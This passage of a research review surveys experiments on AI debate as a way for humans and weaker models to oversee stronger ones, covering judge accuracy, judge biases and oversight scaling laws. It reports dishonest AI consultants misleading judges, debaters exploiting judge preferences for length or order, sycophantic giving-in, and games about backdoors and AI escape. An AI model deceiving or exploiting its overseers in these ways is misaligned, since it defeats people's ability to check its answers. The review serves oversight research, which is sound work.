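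In debate, too, criticism is supposed to undo false persuasion and leave true persuasion intact. But before the correction, the participants whom the AI had misled read a notice that it might have lied to them. The AI making the correction had instructions to rebut false claims rather than to win, and it had the last word. In a debate, each side can accuse the other of lying, and the dishonest side can defend its made-up claims or attack an honest correction.

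Most participants also had a different task from a judge's. The policy questions had no agreed right answer, and the conspiracy experiments asked people how confident they were without rewarding accuracy. The quizzes did have right answers, but participants heard a single adviser argue for one answer. If two equally persuasive AIs argue for opposite answers, their effects could cancel out and leave the judge no better informed. An opponent helps only if its replies weaken a false case more than a true one, which experiments with a single persuader can't measure.

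## Experiments with human judges

Several experiments have measured how much human judges gain from hearing two opposed debaters. Earlier ones used short stories that only the debaters had read. More recent ones used factual claims that many judges already had mistaken beliefs about.

### The first reading-comprehension debates

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested debates with one argument for each of two answers and no replies. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Fourteen experienced writers read the texts and argued for assigned answers in up to 500 characters, with up to three short quotations. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, whether or not it was right.

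The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds for each question. They could open the story but not read all of it in that time. In some rounds they saw only the story, in others they also saw both sides' quotations, and in others they saw the quotations and the arguments. The quotations made them more accurate, and they did best when they saw the quotations without the arguments.

One possible reason was that the two sides never answered each other. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore hired ten writers to add counter-arguments. They also gave judges five minutes instead of 90 seconds, and kept the better 16 of 32 candidate judges. These judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and the quotations, 72.8% when they also had the arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments.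 Differences this small could easily be due to chance. When judges had a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure, they gave about five right answers for every wrong one, with or without arguments.

Parrish and colleagues had people rate a sample of the arguments, and the average score was above 7 out of 10, so poor writing doesn't explain the result. Arguments for right answers scored higher than arguments for wrong ones, yet judges gained nothing from reading the arguments. Debate could have helped only a little, though, because even judges who saw no arguments could consult the story and the best quotations from both sides.

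### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues used questions from the same set but hid the story from the judge completely. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could write up to 750 characters in each round, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted these quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine.

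Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). With samples of this size, the true advantage of debate could be anything from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points. The comparison was also not fully randomised, because the team introduced consultancy only partway through the experiment.

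Judges gave a probability for each answer. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who answered immediately would score −1 for giving the right answer 50% and −0.32 for giving it 80%. The average was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. After questioning a consultant for several rounds, judges therefore did worse on average than if they had answered 50–50 at the start, because the extra rounds lowered their scores and confident mistakes lowered them more.

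The judges' mistakes suggest that an opponent helped by bringing out evidence that a dishonest consultant withheld. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, and in 52% of all mistaken consultancies the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent could quote that evidence, but in 46% of mistaken debates the honest debater overlooked an important passage or argument. In 33% of mistaken debates, including some of the same ones, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing which side they favored, so nobody could answer the last argument. A rule requiring one more round would prevent this.

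Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of 87 AI debates and 80% of 76 AI consultancies. GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers and often repeated quotations. In the consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended a right one.

### AI debaters with checked quotations

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds, with up to 150 words per speech. Software marked the quotations that matched the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. A single consultant had 300 words per round, so judges in both procedures read about the same amount.

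The human judges were 21 people whom the researchers had selected from 30, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. They gave 953 verdicts in the final test. The researchers also ran the experiment with AI judges:

| Help the judge received | Human judges correct | AI judge correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

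Human judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, both when they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions during the exchange (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not make judges more accurate in debates, even though it let them steer the debaters towards whatever they were unsure about. When judges read finished debates, their confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. They were at least 75% confident in 65% of cases, and they were right in 94% of those.

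### More persuasive debaters, more accurate verdicts

Khan and colleagues also tested whether making debaters more persuasive would make judges more or less likely to find the truth. Their main method was best-of-N, in which the debater wrote several versions of each speech, for example 16, and a model picked the most persuasive one. That model couldn't see the story, and neither it nor the debater was told the right answer.

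The team entered 20 debaters in a tournament, using four language models with different amounts of this selection or with a method of rewriting speeches after criticism. They rated the debaters as chess federations rate players:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

where the lead is the difference between the two ratings. A debater with a 200-point lead should win 76% of the time. Each debater received one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones, and the difference measures how much it helps to have the truth on one's side.

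Debaters did better when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was largest for the most persuasive debaters. So when two copies of the same model debated each other, judges were more accurate if the model was more persuasive. Consultants, by contrast, became better at defending wrong answers than right ones after selection, and judges became less accurate.

This is some of the best evidence that rewarding persuasion can favor the truth when there is an opponent. But the judges in the tournament were AI models, so the result doesn't show that people would benefit in the same way. Choosing among 16 speeches also puts much less pressure on a debater than long training does, and may never produce the arguments that exploit a judge most effectively. The models had also already been trained with RLHF, which may have made them more inclined to be honest than a deceptive model would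 be.

### Finding evidence and judging arguments

In all these experiments, the debaters had information that the judges lacked, so judges may have done better because the honest debater quoted the decisive passage rather than because the debate exposed bad reasoning.

The early studies may have found no benefit, and the later ones a benefit, because their comparison groups had different information. Parrish's team gave the comparison group both sides' quotations, so any benefit had to come from the arguments. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges without help had neither the story nor any quotations. The rise in accuracy from 60% to 88% therefore includes the effect of the quotations as well as whatever the arguments contributed.

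In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges did better with debate even though the debaters revealed less of the story. Over a full session, debaters revealed 3.5% of it on average, while human consultants revealed 5.8%. The number of quotations therefore does not fully explain the result. The debaters' quotations may have been more useful because two opponents chose them. The team also suggests that a claim may become more believable when an informed opponent fails to refute it, which would be a benefit of the arguing as well as the evidence. To separate these two explanations, researchers could give one group of judges both debaters' quotations without the speeches, as Parrish's team did, while hiding the rest of the story.

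Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on evidence the judge can trust. Without checked quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Nobody has strong feelings about the plot of an unfamiliar story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose claims about COVID-19 instead, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people who accepted the mainstream scientific view of the disease and 34 who were sceptical of it. GPT-4o argued for assigned answers, with access to reference sources that it could cite, and judges could ask questions. The 68 judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and gave a verdict before and after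 each one:

| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Judges were about ten points more accurate after debate than after consultancy (p < 0.01). The difference was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptical ones, where it could be due to chance (p = 0.2). Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, but the difference was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy. When mainstream judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, 39.5% of their final verdicts were still right, compared with 60.9% for sceptical judges.

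The 448 debates also provide less information than 448 debates that each had a different judge. Each person judged several claims, and someone who is careless or stubborn about one claim will probably be careless or stubborn about others.

Rahman and colleagues ran similar debates with AI judges. Judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19 were right 78.5% of the time, while those without such a role were right 69.8% of the time, about the same as human judges.

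Strong opinions are not the only problem, since Liu and colleagues found that cognitive biases can compromise people's verdicts in AI debates.

### Correcting mistaken beliefs about technology

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published an experiment with 507 participants, each of whom took part only once. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about, such as supersonic passenger travel. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. A person who thinks no supersonic aircraft has ever flown is likely to reject it. The false statement was that the government funded some exploratory research and then gave up.

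Participants chose a statement, read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In another version, the question after the debate was about a different aspect of the same topic, to see whether people had revised the underlying belief. A consultancy group questioned a single copy of the model that argued for an assigned statement. The p-values below allow for the number of tests the team ran:

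| Procedure | People | Correct before | Correct after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |

The p-value in the last two rows means that chance could easily explain the results.

The main result comes from 23 people who changed their answers after the debate, 19 from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. If switches in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time, or 2.8% after correcting for multiple tests. So debate probably moved people towards the truth.

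It is less clear that debate made them good judges. Fifty-three of the 92 ended up with the right answer. If all 92 had guessed at random, the result would be at least that far from an even split about one time in six. The group also started below 50%, so anyone who guessed again would tend to raise its accuracy. Guessing again may account for part of the rise, but it is unlikely on its own to produce 19 switches to the right answer and only four to the wrong one.

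The comparison with consultancy is also weaker than it looks. The consultancy group didn't improve, but it had started ten points higher, and the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. The groups differed more clearly in confidence. Consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 while accuracy slipped, whereas debate raised both, with confidence going from 58 to 68.

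People who started with a false belief about the general topic seemed to gain most from debate. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, while everyone else's rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. With fewer than 50 people in each group, neither change was statistically significant after correction.

### Votes and discussions

The highest accuracy came from combining several people's verdicts. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and gave more weight to the more confident votes. Before the debate, 33 groups (45.8%) were right, compared with 47 (65.3%) after it (p = 0.028). Guessing is unlikely to explain the final figure, since 72 coin tosses would land at least that far from an even split only about 1% of the time.

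The members of these groups never met. The team formed the groups afterwards from people in three of its experiments, including some of the 92 judges in the main debate condition, so the result comes from much of the same data and is not independent confirmation. Weighting votes by confidence made little difference. After the debate, a simple majority vote was right in 45 of the 72 groups, only two fewer than the weighted vote. Individuals in the three experiments were right about 59% of the time after debate. If their errors were unrelated, the jury theorem implies that a majority of three such people would be right 63% of the time, and the simple majority was right 62.5% of the time.

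Discussing the question did not clearly improve judges' accuracy. In one experiment, small groups read the debate and then discussed the question in a chat room for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, each person discussed the question with two AI models, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could be due to chance.

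### The same debates before AI judges

Debate had mixed effects when Carro and colleagues replaced the human judges with AI models. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068), and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers think debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks. The larger models already knew most of the facts, so they had little to learn from a debate but could still be persuaded to give up a right answer.

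To imitate misinformed people, the team instructed some AI judges to hold a false belief about the general topic. Debate helped some of these judges and not others. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The team also told these judges to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons, so their verdicts may reflect how each model handled two conflicting instructions rather than how well it judged the arguments.

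The team then put AI judges on panels of three or seven, gave some of them true beliefs and others false ones, and had them discuss each debate. When every panel member was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority often gave in, and those who were right did so more often than those who were wrong:

| Panel | Right minority judges who gave in | Wrong minority judges who gave in |
|---|---|---|
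| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Wrong minorities therefore held their positions better than right ones in the uniform panels, even though the right ones had reported more confidence beforehand. This is a warning sign for any procedure that relies on the truth winning a discussion, but the evidence is not strong. In one comparison that took confidence into account, the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.22). The models may also have held on to false beliefs more firmly because of how the team instructed them, rather than because the false arguments were better.

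Mixed panels reversed the pattern, and the contrast with uniform panels was clear for panels of seven (p < 0.001). The accuracy of judges on mixed panels of seven rose from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion. The members of these panels came from several AI models and also played people of different religions, genders and political views, so the experiment can't show which kind of diversity mattered. Forcing a uniform panel to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels with a well-informed majority gave up right answers.

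### Debate compared with asking the AI

Most of these experiments compare debate with assigned-side consultancy rather than open consultancy, where the AI gives its own answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can improve on the AI's own answer when they know the AI is usually but not always right.

In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could question GPT-3.5, which itself answered three of the four correctly. Half first read arguments the AI had written for both possible answers, much like a debate with one speech per side. Participants answered 71% of the questions correctly, significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the AI's answer. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the planned analysis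 found no significant benefit from the arguments.

In the second study, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. The half who also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without the list. Ten people who did the research without any AI help also scored 73%. Participants were on average more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias.

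In their 2025 paper, they added that they knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. The experiments on COVID-19 and technology don't provide one, because both compared debate with assigned-side consultancy. The technology results suggest that asking a model for its answer would have worked much better than debate. Before any debate, GPT-5.2 chose the true statement about 85% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 93% of the time, compared with 57.6% for judges who read a debate and 65.3% for the weighted votes. Similarly, GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the stories that Khan and colleagues used, while people judging its debates were right 88% of the time on a similar set of questions.

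Accepting the AI's answer works only if the AI is knowledgeable and honest, and debate is meant for cases where nobody can be sure of that. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, although the team hadn't planned that analysis. Whether such help is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Across the whole study, people reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI was wrong, or 38%. Their overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 100 of its 576 right answers, or 18%. At those rates, people would have been more accurate than the AI only if it had been right less than about 68% of the time.

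## Experiments with AI judges

Human verdicts take a lot of time and money. AI models are cheaper, which let Kenton and colleagues make about five million model calls for a 2024 study in which weaker models judged stronger ones. Researchers can also choose how much weaker an AI judge is than the debaters. The same judge can decide a question with and without a debate, because it doesn't remember seeing the question before. Developers may want AI judges for training too, since training needs a verdict on every debate.

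AI judges are an imperfect substitute for people, though. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues compared the two on more than 600 debate speeches. Larger models came close to individual people's judgements in some respects but judged quite differently overall. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debates that helped people made some AI judges less accurate.

### Biases of AI judges

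Elasky and colleagues list several known biases of AI judges, which tend to favor text in a certain position, longer text, and their own output.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how the order of the parties in a court case affects an AI judge's verdict. They tested 20 judges, some of which were the same model using different amounts of reasoning. Each judge read an argument for each party and picked a winner. When the researchers swapped the order, between 11% and 58% of the verdicts changed, depending on the judge. Three judges consistently favored the party that came first, and five favored the party that came second.

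A judge can also be unreliable without favouring either position. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning chose the first party 51% of the time, but swapping the order changed 58% of its verdicts, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Experimenters usually randomise the order, which stops a position bias from helping the right answer on average. Randomising doesn't make individual verdicts more reliable, which matters in training because each verdict is used as a reward.

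In the training runs described earlier, the judge's preference for length let Bob win with longer and longer critiques. In the court cases, five of the 20 judges significantly favored the advocate who made more separate points, and three favored the one who made fewer. Because judges differ, a debater trained with one might learn habits that fail with another.

The evidence that judges favor related models is more tentative. In the 2024 study, judges from Google's Gemini family rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability would suggest. Such a preference matters less when both debaters are copies of one model, but it could still make a judge too likely to accept a solution written by a related model.

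### Nine tasks in 2024

Earlier experiments had relied mostly on stories that the judge couldn't read. Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, only the debaters could see the source text. In the other six, the judge saw the same material as the debaters. Five of these covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and the sixth used images. Both debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old, and each of four models of different strength served as judge.

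Judges were more accurate with debate than with assigned-side consultancy on every kind of task. A harder test is whether they did better than they would have done alone:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, text hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, everything visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
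| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The second column leaves out the image task, where only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge and where debate made no clear difference. On tasks with a hidden text, every judge did best when it could read the text directly.

The researchers think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as strong as the debaters. Only the other two judges had a useful capability gap with the debaters. One of them gained a little from debate, and the other may not have gained at all. The researchers suggest that the judges had been trained much more on answering questions than on judging debates, and that training them as judges might help. Adding rounds or choosing the best of four candidate speeches made little difference. Asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict either made no difference or lowered their accuracy, perhaps because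 they relied on their own weaker reasoning instead of the debaters'.

The study also compared open consultancy with a debate in which one AI chose its answer and an opponent had to argue for the other answer. On the text-only tasks with everything visible, the AI chose correctly 84% of the time. In open consultancy, judges believed it about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. An opponent helped them catch many more of the wrong choices, but also led them to reject more of the right ones. If an opponent makes the judge reject a tenth of the 84 right answers in every 100, it must also expose more than half of the 16 wrong ones to make up for the loss. On these tasks, debate was roughly as accurate as open consultancy for the strongest judge and less accurate for weaker ones.

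### Five pairs of models on code and logic

In 2026, Elasky and colleagues returned to questions on which the judge can see everything, using newer models and proposer-critic debate. The critic could agree with the solution, and both debaters argued their positions over two rounds before a weaker judge gave its verdict. The researchers compared this with open consultancy on the same solutions, using 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver works out a rule from examples and must produce an exact grid.

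They scored judges by macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "wrong", they calculated

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and then averaged the two results. For the verdict "wrong", a hit is a wrong solution that the judge rejects, a false alarm is a correct one that it rejects, and a miss is a wrong one that it accepts. Suppose two judges each evaluate 100 solutions, 80 of them correct:

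| | Judge who accepts everything | Judge who is right on 80% of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong solutions rejected | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| F1 for "correct" | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| F1 for "wrong" | 0 | 0.62 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.74 |

The judges are equally accurate, but only the second one can tell good solutions from bad ones.

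Debate raised macro-F1 in three of the five pairings. The gains below are in hundredths, so 14.0 means a rise of 0.14:

| Debaters (share they solve alone) | Judge (share it solves alone) | Task | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Code | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | Logic | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | Logic | 15.7 |
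| gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | Code | 1.4 (p = 0.23) |
| Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | Code | −0.2 (p = 0.93) |

The last two results don't rule out a small benefit, since the experiment couldn't reliably detect gains smaller than about three to five points. Each judge also came from the same company as its debaters, so the study doesn't show how well a judge from another company would do.

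### One critique does most of the work

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In 94–99% of cases, a judge that saw only the solution and that statement reached the same verdict as it did after a full debate. Adding a second consultant, who wrote and defended a solution independently, made no clear difference to Qwen3.5-35B and made Qwen3-4B a significantly worse judge. The judges therefore needed someone to check the solution, and more text in favor of solutions didn't meet that need. Rebuttals may still matter when debaters are trained to win, which this experiment didn't test.

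In the three successful pairings, debate mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions, while they rejected correct ones about as often as before. One judge followed a different pattern when the researchers looked at the opening critique alone. These are the changes, in percentage points, when a judge that had seen only a solution also saw the critique:

| Judge | Acceptance of correct solutions | Acceptance of wrong solutions |
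|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | +1.8 | −35.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +12.3 | −20.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +33.3 | +8.5 |

Without a critique, Opus 4.5 rejected many correct solutions to puzzles it couldn't solve itself, so it gained most from a critic that could confirm them. A critic forced to disagree could not have done this.

### When a judge can use a critic

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps under two conditions. One is that the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution. It isn't enough for the critic to be better at checking solutions than at writing them. Debaters in all five pairings met that lower standard, solving 60–74% of the problems and scoring 76–91% when they checked solutions. But in the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at checking, so the judge had nothing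 to gain from listening to it.

The other condition is that the judge must check the critic's claims. Suppose the critic says that a program crashes when its input is an empty list. A judge can trace what the program does with an empty list. Or it can treat the claim as testimony, note that the critic is worried and the proposer is not, and side with whichever sounds more convincing. The researchers reviewed a sample of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself:

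| Judge | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% |

The two judges that did not benefit from debate checked less when a critic was present, as if the critic had already done the checking.

Both conditions held in three pairings and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether each is necessary. The researchers warn that five pairings are enough to support a hypothesis but not to establish a law, and that both conditions may partly reflect the models' general capability.

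A further experiment fits the first condition. The researchers kept the debates between copies of Qwen3.5-122B but changed the judge or its instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example of its own. The simpler one left this out. The macro-F1 scores, multiplied by 100, were:

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
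| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 80.5 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 |

The score with debate hardly changed, while the score with consultancy rose by almost 13 points. With the strongest judge and the simpler prompt, the remaining advantage of debate could be due to chance (p = 0.12). About half of the original 14-point gain therefore came from a prompt that made the smaller judge worse at evaluating a solution without a critic. But the simpler prompt lowered the scores of gpt-oss-20B, partly because that judge more often failed to give its verdict in the required format.

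In the successful pairings, the judge's score after reading the critique was within three points of the critic's own score. A developer who trusted the critic could drop the judge and use the critic's opinion directly. The judge is meant to protect against a dishonest critic, but these critics could choose their side and hadn't been trained to mislead. The experiment shows that a weak judge can benefit from good advice, which is easier than resisting bad advice from a skilled opponent. Developers would need questions with known answers to tell whether the critic is better than the judge, and the results may not carry over to questions whose answers are unknown.

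The answers used to score a judge can themselves be wrong. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, debate seemed to make the judge accept 90% of wrong solutions, compared with 30% when it saw only the solution. The researchers traced this to errors in the tasks and found problems in 57% of them. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day, which gives ten dates for 1 to 10 January, but the official test expected nine. A judge that correctly accepted a solution that returned ten was marked wrong.

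### How far the judge can fall behind

If debate works only when the judge is strong enough to check the arguments, it may fail as the gap in ability between AI systems and their judges grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how quickly this would happen. They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots. The ratings work like those Khan and colleagues gave their debaters, so a model with a 400-point lead should win 91% of the time. The researchers had models of different strength play four games in which one side oversees the other, including debate, where the judge is the overseer.

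Judges with higher general ratings did better in debate, but debaters with higher ratings were no better at defeating the judge. The researchers had expected the result for debaters, because each debater faces an opponent. The pattern was similar on three of the four sets of questions, but on the fourth, the judge's ability made little difference either. The overall result is hopeful for oversight because it suggests that developers can improve debate by improving the judge.

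Engels and colleagues also modelled oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next stage. Every stage has to succeed, so two stages that each work 80% of the time work together only 64% of the time. With a 400-point gap between the first overseer and the final system, they estimate these chances of success under the best number of stages:

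| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, where players try to identify a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in computer code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

Debate's lead is misleading because a judge who guesses at random is right 50% of the time, while random play almost never succeeds in the other games. Debate's estimate of 51.7% is therefore barely better than chance. The estimates fall further as the gap grows, and debate's approaches 50%.

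These figures are extrapolations. The models' ratings in the study spanned only 274 points, and each set of debate questions had only 20 items. The general rating is also a crude measure of the ability a judge needs. In the 2026 study, Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13% of the logic puzzles, while its debaters solved 63%, and it still benefited from their debates.

### Following the better advocate

Researchers knew the right answers in all these experiments, but Suttle and Lillis studied cases in which nobody does. They took 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the judges had disagreed, and had four AI models write arguments of up to 300 words for each party. An AI judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different models. The models were assigned to parties at random, so over many trials the merits of the cases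 couldn't favor any model. If the models' skill at arguing made no difference, each would win half the time.

Every judge was open to persuasion. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won an average of 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the strongest won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

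A judge that doesn't follow the better advocate may have formed its own view of the case, or it may be unable to tell which argument is better. To separate these possibilities, the researchers asked each judge to decide cases without any arguments, and then gave it only an argument for the opposite result:

| Judge | Wins by the stronger advocate | Reversals after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|
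| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 70% | 93% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 82% |

GPT-5-nano looks as independent as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the first column, but almost any argument changed its verdict when it was given only one side. Given two arguments, it apparently couldn't choose between them, so its verdicts were close to random.

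Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a different weakness. When the researchers showed it its own earlier verdict and had a user argue against that verdict, the model gave in 55% of the time. They attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Debate offers some protection because the judge hears two opposed positions and can't agree with both.

A judge can reasonably be swayed by a better argument, since courts hear both parties in case the judge has missed something. It therefore matters whether the stronger advocates won through legal content or through style. In one test, two copies of the same advocate argued against each other, and only one had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin, so content has some influence. But the AI judges in effect ranked GPT-4o last, while two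 law graduates who compared the advocates' arguments did not, so the judges may have responded to features that lawyers consider unimportant. The graduates are an unreliable standard, however, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

If each case has a right answer, favoring the stronger advocate limits how accurate such a judge can be. Suppose the stronger advocate represents the right side in 50 cases and the wrong side in another 50, and wins 90 of the 100. At least 40 of those wins must be for the wrong side, so the judge is right in at most 60 cases. If the stronger advocate wins only 58, the judge could be right in as many as 92. Developers who give both sides to one model could still face this problem if training made it better in one role than in the other.

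If a case has no single right answer, the objection is that a party can unfairly lose for having the weaker advocate. Suttle and Lillis consider it a political question how much of this unfairness a justice system should tolerate, and they haven't compared their AI judges with experienced human ones. The effect of order is easier to assess, because hearing the same two arguments in reverse order gives a judge no reason to change its verdict. Even the most consistent of the 20 judges changed 11% of its verdicts when the order was reversed.

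## Experiments that train debaters to win

If a judge changes its verdict when two arguments swap places, a debater could learn to exploit that. In most experiments so far, the debaters could not learn to do so because they were ordinary models following instructions. Suppose a trick fools a judge nine times out of ten, but untrained debaters use it in only one solution out of 1,000. In a test on 1,000 of their solutions, the trick would cause about one mistake, and the judge would look reliable. But training rewards the trick whenever it works, so the debater uses it more often, until it may appear in nearly every solution.

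Debate may inform a judge well at first but fail once the debaters have practised against that judge on many thousands of problems, so training is the decisive test of debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but they made the debaters more persuasive only by selecting among sampled speeches, not by training them.

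### Early attempts with hidden stories

Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes training versions of Claude 2 to debate questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's, and its reward depended on how strongly the judge preferred its answer. Anthropic also trained the judge, using the correct answers, at the same time. On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. These figures average over the same set of debaters, so the improvement came from training the judge. Stronger debaters had no clear effect on accuracy, and the experiment did not include consultancy for comparison.

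Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had first trained to imitate human verdicts. They then trained a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, to win two-round debates in front of this judge. Against other versions of itself, the debater won 31% of the time before this training and 67% after it, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. When they trained a consultant instead, it also became more convincing, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

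After training, debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story, and the versions that did best with the original judge also did best with another one. Consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more, and their success carried over less well to the other judge.

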